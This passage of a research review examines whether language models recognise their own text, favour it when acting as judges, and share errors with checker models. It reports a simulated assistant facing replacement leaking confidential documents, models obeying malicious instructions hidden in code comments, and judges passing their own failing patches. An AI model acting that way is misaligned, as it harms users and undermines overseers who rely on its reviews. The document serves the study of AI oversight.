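A model that says "yes" to 10% of texts at random would therefore be 82% accurate, and one that says "yes" to 22% would be about 72% accurate. Accuracy here mostly measures how rarely a model claims a text as its own. DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT-5 and Grok almost never claimed one, so they scored close to 90% while missing nearly all of their own texts. GLM-4.5 claimed almost half of all texts, most of them wrongly. No model's F1 reached 30%.

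A "no" may also reflect caution rather than a failure to recognise the text. GPT-5 wrote in its reasoning that "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea". A model trained to avoid unsupported claims could find a text vaguely familiar and still deny writing it.

The models did no better when they had to name the author from a list, which removes the option of answering "no". They were right between 10% and 11% of the time, and guessing would give 10%. They named a GPT or Claude model in 94% of their answers on short texts and 97.7% on long ones, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. GPT-4.1 always named itself, so it had perfect recall on its own texts without recognising them.

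In the reasoning that Bai and colleagues collected, models often associated good writing with GPT and Claude. GPT-5 even ruled itself out on the grounds that GPT-5 had not come out yet. This mistake is understandable, because most of a model's training text predates its release and contains little about how it writes.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) notes that trained classifiers can attribute generated text to its source model with high accuracy, so the texts do contain evidence of their source. The chat models either didn't pick up this evidence or didn't know which name went with which style.

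### Quality and the assistant's voice

Other researchers have found that models do recognise their own text. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, trace much of the disagreement to how researchers ask the question. They tested up to 21 models on summaries, conversations, answers to safety-related questions and computer code. They showed a model either one text or a pair, placed either in the user's message or as if they were the assistant's earlier replies. For single texts, they gave equal weight to a model's own texts and other models' texts, so a model that always said "no" would score 50%.

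The models did better with pairs, but partly because they tended to claim the better text. St. Amand and colleagues compared accuracy with the models' ratings on Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between two answers. When both texts of a pair appeared in the user's message, accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for every 100 points by which the judging model outranked its rival. Against much weaker models it was nearly perfect, and against stronger ones it fell below chance. A judge that simply picked the better answer would produce the same pattern without recognising anything. (A judge that rates its own answers too highly could also produce the link between authorship and quality.)

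Quality doesn't fully explain the results. The team estimated how well each model would do against a rival with an equal rating. Of 23 model configurations, 21 scored above 50% with pairs of texts in the user's message, and 19 did with single texts. When single texts appeared as the assistant's earlier replies, only 8 of 12 did, and all 12 were within five points of chance. Even the stronger results may not come from style alone, because the experiment didn't control for text length or correctness.

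Training can improve a model's ability to recognise its own writing. The team fine-tuned three open models on a few hundred examples of the models' own text and others' text, and the models generally improved on question formats they had not trained on. But the same method could teach a model to claim another model's text as its own, so the models seem to learn to link the word "mine" with whatever style the examples label that way.

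G. found much stronger recognition in Llama-3.1-70B, using one-sentence summaries of news articles. Llama put the probability that it had written a summary at 0.85–0.88 for its own summaries and close to zero for human ones. However, the probability was about as high for summaries written by its base model. The test was also small, with about 30 summaries of each type.

A further experiment shows that Llama was recognising its assistant's usual style. G. told it to write summaries as various characters, then asked the ordinary assistant whether it had written them. The probability of a yes was 0.89 for the librarian's summaries but only 0.05 for the pirate's, although the same weights had produced both. A provenance detector that works this way would be easy to evade, since a user could ask the model to write in a different style.

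### Familiarity that the answer leaves out

A model can respond differently to its own text without being able to say so. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured entropy, which is how widely a model spreads its probabilities over the possible next tokens. It is zero when the model is certain of the next token. Five chat models answered the same 20 prompts, and each model then read all the answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's.

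The effect was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters. At about 70 billion it was 0.1 to 0.4 nats, roughly as if the model had 10% to 50% more words to choose from when reading someone else's answer. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B didn't show it. In OLMo 3, an open model whose developers publish snapshots from each stage of training, the effect appeared after training on example conversations, but only for text in the assistant's turn. After training on people's preferences between pairs of answers, it also appeared for text in the user's turn.

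A model's hidden states can separate its own text from human text much better. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) had four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters write one- or two-sentence summaries of BBC articles. They then gave each model its own summaries and the BBC's, averaged its hidden states at one layer, and trained a linear classifier on the averages. The classifier's AUROC was between 0.986 and 0.9999, even when the model did not see the original prompt.

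Without the prompt, perplexity failed at the same task. Its AUROC was about 0.5 for the three Llama models and 0.32 for Ministral, which tended to assign lower perplexity to the human summaries than to its own. With the prompt, the AUROC rose to at least 0.97. So the hidden states contained evidence about a text's origin that averaging the log-probabilities had lost.

The experiment used a classifier trained on labelled examples, much like the Grover detector. Nobody asked the models anything, so the result doesn't show that they recognise themselves. The experiment also compared each model's summaries only with human ones, so the classifier may have learned what machine summaries look like in general, or what distinguishes the BBC's house style.

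Ardoin and colleagues also tested planting a signature by adding a fixed random pattern to a model's hidden states while it wrote. They then looked for traces of that pattern when the same model read the text. With Llama-3.1-8B, a classifier could tell which of two patterns had influenced a news text, with an F1 of 99.1%. The method is useful for attribution, but like the watermarks in pictures, it depends on a deliberately added signal.

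### Recognising a turn in the same conversation

Chat models have more evidence about whether they wrote a text when it is part of the current conversation. Many developer interfaces let a user write the opening of the assistant's reply, which is called prefilling. The model can then compare that opening with what it would have generated.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tests whether Anthropic's Claude models make this comparison using their own earlier hidden states. The experimenter asked a model for the first word that came to mind after reading a sentence, but filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's answer. When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. The experimenter then repeated the test, this time adding the pattern for "bread" to the model's hidden states while it read the original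 sentence. The model now often accepted the word as intended, and sometimes made up a reason. Adding the pattern after the word had appeared didn't have this effect, so the model's answer seems to depend partly on its hidden states from before the word appeared.

The ability is unreliable. In a related test, Lindsey added patterns for concepts to models' hidden states and asked the models whether they noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, noticed and correctly named the concept in only about 20% of trials, although it gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The method also puts a model in a situation that doesn't occur in ordinary use. If a user pastes an essay the model wrote last week into a new chat, the hidden states from when the model wrote it are gone.

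G. and Lindsey examined whether such reports use the same signal as the drop in entropy. They asked Llama-3.1-70B to "think of a food" and prefilled its reply with "Haggis is". Llama correctly reported that someone else had written the opening. They then replaced its stored record of the request with that of a request specifically about haggis, leaving the reply unchanged, and Llama stopped reporting a prefill. When they applied only the part of this change that corresponded to surprise and entropy, Llama still reported a prefill. The rest of the change produced the full effect. Llama therefore seemed to compare the reply with its plan, without using the measure of surprise that could also have revealed the prefill.

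In an ordinary conversation a model may not need to recognise its writing from the text alone, because the chat software labels each message as coming from the user or the assistant. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put identical text under different labels in 25 open models. In 13 of them, the hidden states clearly distinguished messages under the assistant's label from the others, but only seven of the 13 could also identify which messages were theirs, and none of the other 12 could. One of the seven, Qwen3.8-27B, answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 for messages under the assistant's label and at most 0.07 for the same words under other labels.

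Li and colleagues then edited the hidden states of six of the seven successful models so that an assistant message looked internally like a user message, and the models stopped claiming to have written it. The reverse edit made them more likely to claim a user's message. Telling the two apart is useful for an agent that has to keep its own earlier decisions separate from instructions in a document. But the ability depends on the message's user or assistant label rather than the writing, so a model can claim words it never wrote if someone puts them in the assistant's turn, and the label can't help it recognise its own essay when a user pastes it in.

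## Does a model judge its own work too kindly?

Companies often use language models as judges, which rate outputs or choose between them, because human reviewers are slow and expensive. A judge that is a copy of the generator is looking for faults in its own work. Its ability to recognise that work matters here only if recognition, or something that goes with it, makes the judge more lenient. Researchers use the term "self-preference" for a model's tendency to rate its own outputs above others of equal quality.

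### Does recognition cause favouritism?

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) proposed that models favour their own text because they recognise it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarise 2,000 news articles from the XSUM and CNN/DailyMail datasets. Each model then compared its own summary of an article with one by a human or another model. In one test it had to pick the summary it had written, and in the other the summary it preferred. The team asked every question twice, swapping the order of the summaries, and averaged the probability the model gave to its own.

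On XSUM, GPT-4 scored 0.67 for recognizing its own summaries and 0.71 for preferring them. On CNN/DailyMail, it scored 0.75 and 0.91. Llama 2 scored about 0.51 on both measures for both datasets, and it usually changed its preference when the order of the summaries changed.

Human raters preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's in 57% of comparisons and to Llama 2's in 63%. That lead seems too small to justify a score of 0.91. The comparison is rough, though, because the models also judged their own summaries against human-written ones, which the raters didn't assess.

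To test for a causal link, the team trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to pick out their own summaries, using up to 500 articles, and then measured preference again. As a control, they trained the models on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary. The table shows some of the results for GPT-3.5.

| Extra training | Recognition, XSUM | Preference, XSUM | Recognition, CNN | Preference, CNN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
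| None | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Pick its own summary (XSUM) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Pick its own summary (CNN) | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Pick the longer summary (CNN) | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

The better a model recognizes its own writing, the more it prefers it, and the relationship is nearly linear. Panickssery and colleagues called this initial evidence that recognition causes preference, but said that a correlation can't prove it. They also checked whether training had improved the models' summaries, which would have justified the preference. The judges slightly preferred the summaries from before the training, so it hadn't improved them.

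The control tasks were meant to rule out side effects of the training, but the last row of the table suggests one that would explain the whole pattern. After learning to pick the longer summary, GPT-3.5 rarely picked its own CNN summaries, whether it was asked about authorship or preference. It was probably still picking the longer summary. The prompts for all these tasks are nearly identical and require the answer "1" or "2", so a model trained on hundreds of them could easily learn to ignore the question. Training on recognition would then raise the preference score even if recognition had no effect on preference in an ordinary model.

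The researchers also tried telling the judge who had written each summary. On XSUM, GPT-4's preference for its own summary was 0.73 with correct labels and 0.32 with the labels swapped. On CNN/DailyMail, swapping the labels only lowered it from 0.94 to 0.89, and Llama 2's preference hardly changed on either dataset. So author labels could affect some models' preferences on some texts, but this doesn't show that a model recognises its own text without a label.

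### A taste for familiar text

A judge could favour its own text without recognising it. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, suggested that judges favour any text that is predictable to them, which usually includes their own.

One study measured this bias using conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers. A judge's bias score is how often it agrees with people who preferred its own answer, minus how often it agrees with people who preferred the other one. GPT-4 agreed with 94.5% of the votes for its own answers but only 42.5% of the votes against them. The difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among eight models. Three of the eight had negative scores, meaning they tended to underrate their own answers.

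The team then calculated the perplexity of each answer under six open models and grouped the comparisons by the difference in perplexity between the two answers. Most of the models preferred the answer with lower perplexity, and four of them did so more strongly than people did. When the differences in perplexity were similar, most of the models chose an answer about equally often whether or not they had written it, so authorship itself seemed to have little effect.

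This is decent evidence that familiarity affects judges, but weaker evidence that it explains self-preference. The experiment leaves out GPT-4, the model with the largest bias, because OpenAI didn't make the necessary probabilities available. One open model, oasst-pythia-12b, favoured low-perplexity answers more than people did but underrated its own, which isn't what the explanation predicts. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026), a later study of twelve newer models, found that self-preference was related to output length and to the judge's ability to recognise its own work, but less to perplexity.

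### Better answers and harder questions

A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. If a model gets 90% of a set of questions right and its rival gets 50%, a perfect judge will usually choose the stronger model's answer, even when the judge is that model. To avoid counting such choices as bias, researchers began to look only at comparisons where the judge's own answer was worse.

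Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that this correction creates another problem. If a model answered a question wrongly, the question is probably hard for it, so it may be bad at judging any answer to that question. When it picks its own wrong answer, it may just be guessing.

Their correction works as follows:

1. Find a question that the judge answered wrongly and a rival answered correctly.
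2. Measure the probability that the judge votes for its own wrong answer over the rival's.
3. Replace the judge's answer with a wrong answer from another model, keep the rival's answer, and measure again.
4. Subtract the second probability from the first.

If the judge votes for its own wrong answers 50% of the time and for other models' wrong answers 45% of the time, only the 5-point difference counts as self-preference. For open-ended tasks, where no answer is strictly wrong, other models decide which answer is worse.

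Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies with this correction, using 16 models and 37,448 comparisons. The table gives four of the results.

| Judge and task | Cases | Votes for its own worse answer | Surplus after correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple-choice exam questions | 145 | 35.5% | 0.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, multiple-choice exam questions | 58 | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
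| Qwen2.5 72B, mathematics | 20 | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
| GPT-4, CNN/DailyMail summaries | 59 | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

On average, the correction removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. The average slightly overstates the effect because it includes cases where the correction removed more than 100%, making the measured self-preference negative. Capping those cases at 100% would lower the average to about 85%.

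The remaining bias is mostly small or absent in small models, but some large models still favour their own wrong answers by around 20 points. Asking the judge to reason step by step before voting didn't reliably reduce this bias, and often made the Qwen models more biased.

The last row comes from a repeat of Panickssery and colleagues' summarisation experiment, and it counts against the original claim about recognition. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were both more likely to vote for another model's inferior summary than for an inferior one of their own. However, GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior. If it rated the older GPT models' summaries too generously, it would have labelled only the clearly bad ones inferior, and any judge could easily reject those.

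### Judging failures that a program can check

Pombal and colleagues measured the bias differently and found more of it. They had twelve models judge one another's work against lists of yes-or-no criteria, now a common way to grade models. One set of tasks came from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems. The judge had to say whether a program would pass each of several tests, and running the program showed whether the judge was right.

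For each judge and generator, the overestimation rate is

failed tests that the judge marked as passed / all failed tests.

Pombal and colleagues divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passes its own failed programs by its average rate for failed programs from other developers' models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. A judge that wrongly passes 30% of its own failures and 20% of the others' has a ratio of 1.5.

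Eight of the twelve judges had ratios significantly above 1 on the programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 1.8, GPT-OSS-120B's was 6.0, and GPT-5's was 20.2. The bias was much smaller for simple instructions such as "use no commas", where GPT-5's ratio was about 1.5 and only two judges had ratios significantly above 1.

GPT-5's ratio of 20 is high partly because GPT-5 was so good at judging other models' programs. It judged 97% of all the tests correctly, more than any other judge. A judge that wrongly passes 1% of the others' failures and 20% of its own would have a ratio of 20, but so would a far worse judge that passes 4% and 80%.

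GPT-5's failures may also be harder to spot than those of a weaker model. To check this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how often all twelve judges had assessed them correctly. GPT-5's ratio was about 14 in the two hardest groups, 7 in the next and zero in the easiest. GPT-OSS-120B's ratio was 6.0 overall but only 1.1 in the hardest group, so difficulty explains some of the bias but apparently not all.

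This check measures how hard a program is for judges in general, so it can't show what GPT-5 misunderstands. If GPT-5 misread a problem when it wrote the program, it may misread it again as a judge and pass the program without favouring its own work. (The next section covers these shared errors.) Roytburg's team controlled for this better by repeating their analysis using only answers that were wrong in the same way as the judge's. The results were consistent with the original ones.

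The two papers therefore measure different things, and their results don't necessarily conflict. Roytburg and colleagues isolated the extra credit a judge gives an answer because the answer is its own. Pombal and colleagues measured how much worse a judge is at finding its own failures than other models' failures. That gap includes failures the judge misses because it repeats the misunderstanding that caused them. Someone relying on the judge to catch faults should probably care more about the second measure, since a missed bug does the same damage whatever the reason it was missed.

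Self-preference can also affect published scores. Pombal and colleagues repeated the test on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations whose criteria include matters of taste such as tone. They compared each judge's scores with the majority verdict of five judges from different model families, and corrected for how lenient the judge was overall. GPT-5 gave itself about 4 extra points out of 100, which could change the order of the leading models on a ranking. A small Gemma model gave itself almost 11 extra points, Llama 4 Scout gave itself 2.6, and Llama 4 Maverick gave itself none.

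### The same action, shown as the model's own turn

All these experiments compare different outputs, so differences in quality or difficulty could remain. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the output the same and changing only where it appeared in the conversation. They define self-attribution bias as a model's tendency to rate an action more kindly when the conversation presents it as the model's own.

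They tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A model rated each output on a ten-point scale in up to three formats:

- In a fresh conversation, the user's message contained the output and asked for a rating.
- In a later turn, the output appeared as the assistant's previous message, and the user then asked for a rating.
- In the same turn, the model produced the output and rated it in a single reply.

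One experiment used SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in public software. The models wrote patches, rated how likely the patches were to be correct, and the project's own tests showed which ones worked. The AUROC of the ratings fell from 0.99 in a fresh conversation to 0.92 in a later turn and 0.89 in the same turn. Out of 100 random pairs of patches, the judge would therefore put about 8 in the wrong order in a later turn and 11 in the same turn, instead of 1. (The paper is inconsistent about whether these figures belong to GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.)

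The drop came mainly from failing patches, whose ratings rose more in the model's own turn than the already high ratings of working patches. This bias is especially harmful for fault detection because it most inflates the ratings of patches the judge should reject.

An AUROC of 0.99 is very high for judging code without running it, so the failing patches may have been unusually easy to spot. That makes the drop more striking, because the model did detect the faults when the same patch arrived in a user's message.

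In another experiment, Khullar and colleagues hid instructions in code comments, written as if by the project's maintainers, that encouraged unsafe practices such as building database commands from unchecked user input. They kept the cases where a model had followed these instructions, then asked it to rate the security risk of its patch or decide whether to approve it. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve the patch when it appeared as the model's own work.

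Similar effects appeared when the models used email and other tools. In one simulation, an AI assistant that was about to be replaced could forward confidential documents to outsiders. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of such a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but 0 after it had leaked the documents itself. Large changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common. Letting a model reason more before it answered didn't consistently reduce the bias.

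### Why telling the model has little effect

The same bias mostly did not appear when the user just told the model that it had written the patch. Khullar and colleagues tested this in fresh conversations where the user said the patch came from the model itself, said it came from another AI, or named no author. The average ratings usually stayed within half a point of one another.

*The Quiet Bundling*, a study of two coding agents, found similar evidence for code. It labelled 25 pieces of Python code at random as the work of Claude, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), a human programmer or nobody in particular. The agents didn't rate code more favourably when the label named their own company's product. This differs from GPT-4's reaction to swapped labels on the XSUM summaries, perhaps because newer models are less influenced by labels or because judging code depends less on taste.

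Putting an output in the assistant's turn isn't always enough to produce the bias either. On the coding tasks, the bias was much smaller and often disappeared when the patch in that turn came from a different model. The strongest effects needed both that position and a patch the judge had written itself. Khullar and colleagues infer that the models somehow recognise their own answers, but the researchers don't know how. This recognition may be related to the lower entropy that chat models show on their own answers, though the models don't reliably report that difference when asked about authorship.

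There were exceptions. The models also became more lenient in 200 computer-use scenarios, such as phishing emails and fake virus warnings, even though none of them had produced the actions they rated.

Khullar and colleagues compare the bias to commitment in people, who tend to defend a decision once they have made it. The comparison describes the behaviour well but doesn't explain what happens inside the model. Training may reward a chat model for staying consistent with its earlier replies, and it would be inconsistent for the model to give a low rating to a patch it has just presented as a solution. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

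### Why ordinary tests miss the bias

Developers usually test a judge on a fixed set of outputs whose faults are already known. This is convenient because they can label the set once and reuse it for every new model. But other models or people produced those outputs, so the test leaves out the condition under which self-attribution bias is strongest.

In the coding experiment, AUROC on patches from another model was 0.99 in both the later-turn and same-turn formats, the same as in a fresh conversation. A developer who saw those figures would reasonably conclude that the format didn't matter and choose the cheapest one. But in use, the judge would be rating its own patches, and its AUROC would be 0.92 or 0.89, depending on the format.

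The threshold would be wrong too. Suppose failing patches typically score 3 in the developer's test and working ones score 8, so the developer blocks everything below 5. If the model gives its own failing patches a 6, they will all get through. Khullar and colleagues warn of this kind of error.

To catch the bias, a developer must have the model produce new outputs and judge them in the conversation format the product will use, and must find the real faults by an independent method. For code, that method can be a set of tests. For a leaked document or a misleading email, it probably requires human reviewers, and the developer has to repeat the work for each new model.

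### Anthropic's tests

Anthropic uses Claude models to review the behaviour of other Claude models before release, so it has a practical reason to measure self-preference. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, describes a test of whether Claude is lenient when it believes another Claude model did the work.

The judge reads records of an AI agent at work. In some of them the agent does something unacceptable, such as misleading the user or giving itself extra permissions. The prompt names either Claude or another company's leading model as the record's author, and the judge scores how safe the behaviour was from 0 to 10. The bias is the average difference between the two scores. One small Claude model, which is not among the judges, actually produced all the records, so any difference must come from the stated author.

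| Judge | Bias towards records labelled "Claude" (points out of 10) |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Measurable, especially when reminded that it is Claude |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Noticeable in three of four versions of the test |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | Less than 0.2 |
| An earlier version of Mythos Preview | Less than 0.1, not significantly different from zero |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Up to 0.4, small but significant |
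| Claude Opus 4.8 | None measurable |
| Claude Mythos 5 | None significant |

The figures for Opus 4.7 and 4.8 come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, published in May. The result for Mythos 5 comes from its own *System Card* (2026), published in June. The bias hasn't fallen steadily, since Opus 4.7 had more of it than Opus 4.6.

These results are reassuring about labels, but they provide little evidence about other forms of bias. Khullar and colleagues had already found that a stated author makes little difference in a fresh conversation. Anthropic's test deliberately keeps the judge from seeing its own work, so it can't measure leniency towards text that the judge recognises or finds familiar. It also never presents the agent's actions as the judge's own earlier turn. A model could therefore score zero on this test and still have the problem GPT-5 has with its own programs.

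The bias can matter even when a company compares its own models. Opus 4.7 scored how closely Opus 4.8 and three other Claude models, including Opus 4.7 itself, followed Anthropic's written principles for Claude. Anthropic acknowledged that the scores might reflect Opus 4.7's biases but doubted that these explained much of Opus 4.8's good result. A general preference for Claude would raise all four scores about equally and leave the models' order unchanged, but leniency towards answers that resemble Opus 4.7's own could change the order. The test with labels doesn't rule out such leniency.

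### Judging in a fresh conversation

The simplest remedy for self-attribution bias is to copy the output and the relevant history into a new conversation and ask for the judgement there. This format had an AUROC of 0.99 in the coding experiment. A product can still use a single model to produce the output and review it, as long as the review happens in a separate conversation.

Developers have a financial reason not to start a fresh conversation. When a model answers a follow-up question, the software can reuse the calculations it stored from the earlier conversation. A fresh conversation means processing the whole record again, which can be expensive if an agent has worked for hours. Khullar and colleagues didn't test sessions that long, or sessions in which the software had shortened the earlier history, so the size of the bias in those cases is unknown.

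A fresh conversation removes only the effect of the assistant's turn. Pombal and colleagues gave the judge each output in a separate prompt that didn't mention who had written it, and GPT-5 still passed its own failures at 20 times the rate it passed other models' failures.

### Hiding who wrote it

If a judge favours text that it recognises or finds familiar, disguising the text should reduce the bias. Panickssery and colleagues recommended making this a standard precaution if self-preference turned out to be widespread. A developer could remove explicit clues, such as the model's name and the labels on each message, or have another program reword the text.

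Removing names is easy and harmless, but it can't do much if names have little effect. Rewording goes further because it changes the style and perplexity, but the evidence that it works is less clear than it first seemed. Mahbub and Feng tested whether synonyms and paraphrases reduce self-preference on questions about long reading passages. When Roytburg and colleagues later applied their correction to that setting, two of the three models had no self-preference even before rewording, and the third had a surplus of 6.5 points. Any improvement in the first two models after rewording must have had a cause other than reduced self-preference.

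Which model does the rewording also matters. A copy of the generator would tend to put the text back into its own style. For example, Fast-DetectGPT still flagged most machine-written texts after the model that wrote them had reworded them.

Rewording is also risky when the judge is looking for faults. A summary of a news article can survive a change of wording, but changing one character in a program can remove a bug or add one. A paraphrase of an agent's email could omit the one sentence that reveals a secret. A developer could disguise some of a program's style by renaming variables and deleting comments, without changing what the program does. But the structure of the solution would remain, and a deleted comment may have contained the malicious instruction that explains the fault.

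### Changing the judge or the question

Pombal and colleagues found that judges showed much stronger self-preference when choosing between two outputs than when assessing each one separately, perhaps because a direct comparison makes a judge's own output easier to recognize. Separate assessment requires no extra resources and suits fault detection anyway, since a reviewer usually has one patch to approve or reject.

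The programming results show that precise criteria help less than one might hope. If a program can check a criterion, running the program is better than asking any model.

A panel of judges from different model families can dilute one judge's bias. On the instruction-following tasks, a majority vote of five judges was at least as accurate as its individual members and showed less self-preference, though still some. Including good judges mattered more than including many families. Wataoka and colleagues suggested giving a judge's vote less weight when the text is unusually predictable to that judge. This requires log-probabilities, which the companies behind leading closed models increasingly withhold.

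Developers could also try to train the bias away. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) notes that researchers have paid little attention to reducing self-preference. It experiments with the style of responses and the data used in the later stages of training. Developers would need a test like Roytburg and colleagues' to measure whether such training worked. Otherwise, they might teach a judge to distrust its own answers even when they are right.

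## How much does a second copy add when the first is wrong?

Even without bias toward its own work or any intention to deceive, a judge can miss a fault because it makes the same mistake as the generator. If the generator gives the wrong date for a treaty, for example, a copy would make the same error and accept the date as correct.

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the versions vote on every output. Knight and Leveson tested the idea in 1986 with 27 student programmers at two universities. The students' programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes this to ambiguous specifications that people read the same way, common design strategies and similar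 habits of reasoning.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They obtained 48 working programs in three programming languages, using models from several companies, and ran each program on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently at the same rates.

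Many of the programs contained the same geometrical mistake. The specification requires checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, but the agents computed the circle that passes through all three points. If the points form an obtuse triangle, a smaller circle also contains them.

Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But one very bad program caused more than half of all the failures, and without it the average for single programs would have been about 173. Most of the improvement therefore came from outvoting that program. Voting couldn't correct the geometrical mistake when two of the three programs shared it.

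### The formula for false agreement

False agreement is the event that two models both accept the same false claim. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write its rate as

FA = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

- FA is the share of false claims that both models accept.
- p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts.
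- ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two models' errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the models accept exactly the same false claims.

The formula follows from the definition of correlation. If an error counts as 1 and a correct rejection as 0, the covariance of the two models' errors is FA − p₁p₂. Dividing that by the product of the two standard deviations, √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)), gives ρ, and solving for FA gives the formula. The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors.

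In the table, the generator always accepts 10% of false claims.

| Checker | p₂ | ρ | False agreement | Generator's errors that the checker rejects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 10% | 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| Weakly correlated | 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% | 67% |
| More correlated | 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% | 58% |
| Identical | 10% | 1 | 10.0% | 0% |
| Nearly independent but less accurate | 30% | 0.10 | 4.4% | 56% |

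The last checker's errors are much less correlated with the generator's than those of the checker with a ρ of 0.36, but it catches slightly fewer of the generator's mistakes because it accepts so many false claims. With a ρ of 0.10, a checker has to accept fewer than about 29% of false claims to do better than the more correlated one. At 20%, false agreement would fall to 3.2%. A less accurate checker would probably also reject more true claims, which the formula leaves out.

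### Asking the same model again

If a copy receives the same claim and prompt as the original, and no randomness enters its answer, it returns the same verdict and adds nothing. Random sampling lets copies disagree, which can expose mistakes that the model makes only some of the time.

A second copy can't expose a mistake that the model makes every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked models trivia and science questions and looked for consistent errors, meaning wrong answers that stayed the same in all 15 further samples. On the science questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many consistent errors or slightly more. A standard detector that measures how much the sampled answers vary had an AUROC of 0.82–0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.36–0.54 on consistent ones.

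In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), GPT-4.1 answered graduate-level science questions 50 times each. When at least 80% of its answers agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 is old, so this figure probably overstates how often current models are wrong, but resampling a newer model would still not reveal its consistent errors.

A different model can help here. Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made consistent errors. But Llama is five times larger and may simply know more.

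Tan and colleagues separated the effect of model size from that of model family in a small test. They trained classifiers to find consistent errors in Qwen2.5-7B's answers, using hidden states from Qwen2.5-7B itself and from a second model that read the same answers. The table gives the AUROC of the best combination.

| Second model | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.825 |
| Qwen2.5-3B (same family) | 0.836 |
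| Llama 3.2-3B (different family) | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (same family) | 0.869 |
| Llama 3.1-70B (different family) | 0.879 |

Using a model from a different family added about 0.01, while using a model of around 70 billion parameters instead of 3 billion added more than 0.03. A larger model from the same family was more useful than a small model from a different one.

### How alike are different models' mistakes?

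Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and the other with 71. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. The average was 42% on the larger leaderboard, where random choices would give 13%, and 60% on the smaller one, where random choices would give 33%. (This rate isn't the ρ of the formula, because it says nothing about how often two models are wrong together.)

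Models from the same company agreed on errors more often than models from different companies, by 6.6 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2.2 on the smaller. Sharing an architecture added another 7.6 points on the larger leaderboard. On the smaller leaderboard, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on errors about 13.5 points more often than an average pair. Two strong models from different companies could therefore make more similar errors than two average models from the same company.

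Company names don't reveal every connection between models. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a similarity measure called CAPA that corrects for accuracy. Two very accurate models agree on most questions just because both are right, so CAPA asks how far they agree beyond that:

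CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that the models pick the same option, calculated from the probabilities each gives to the options. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. With four options and 90% accuracy, it is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 × ⅓ ≈ 0.813. If the models agree on 90% of questions, CAPA is (0.90 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813) ≈ 0.46. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means they always agree.

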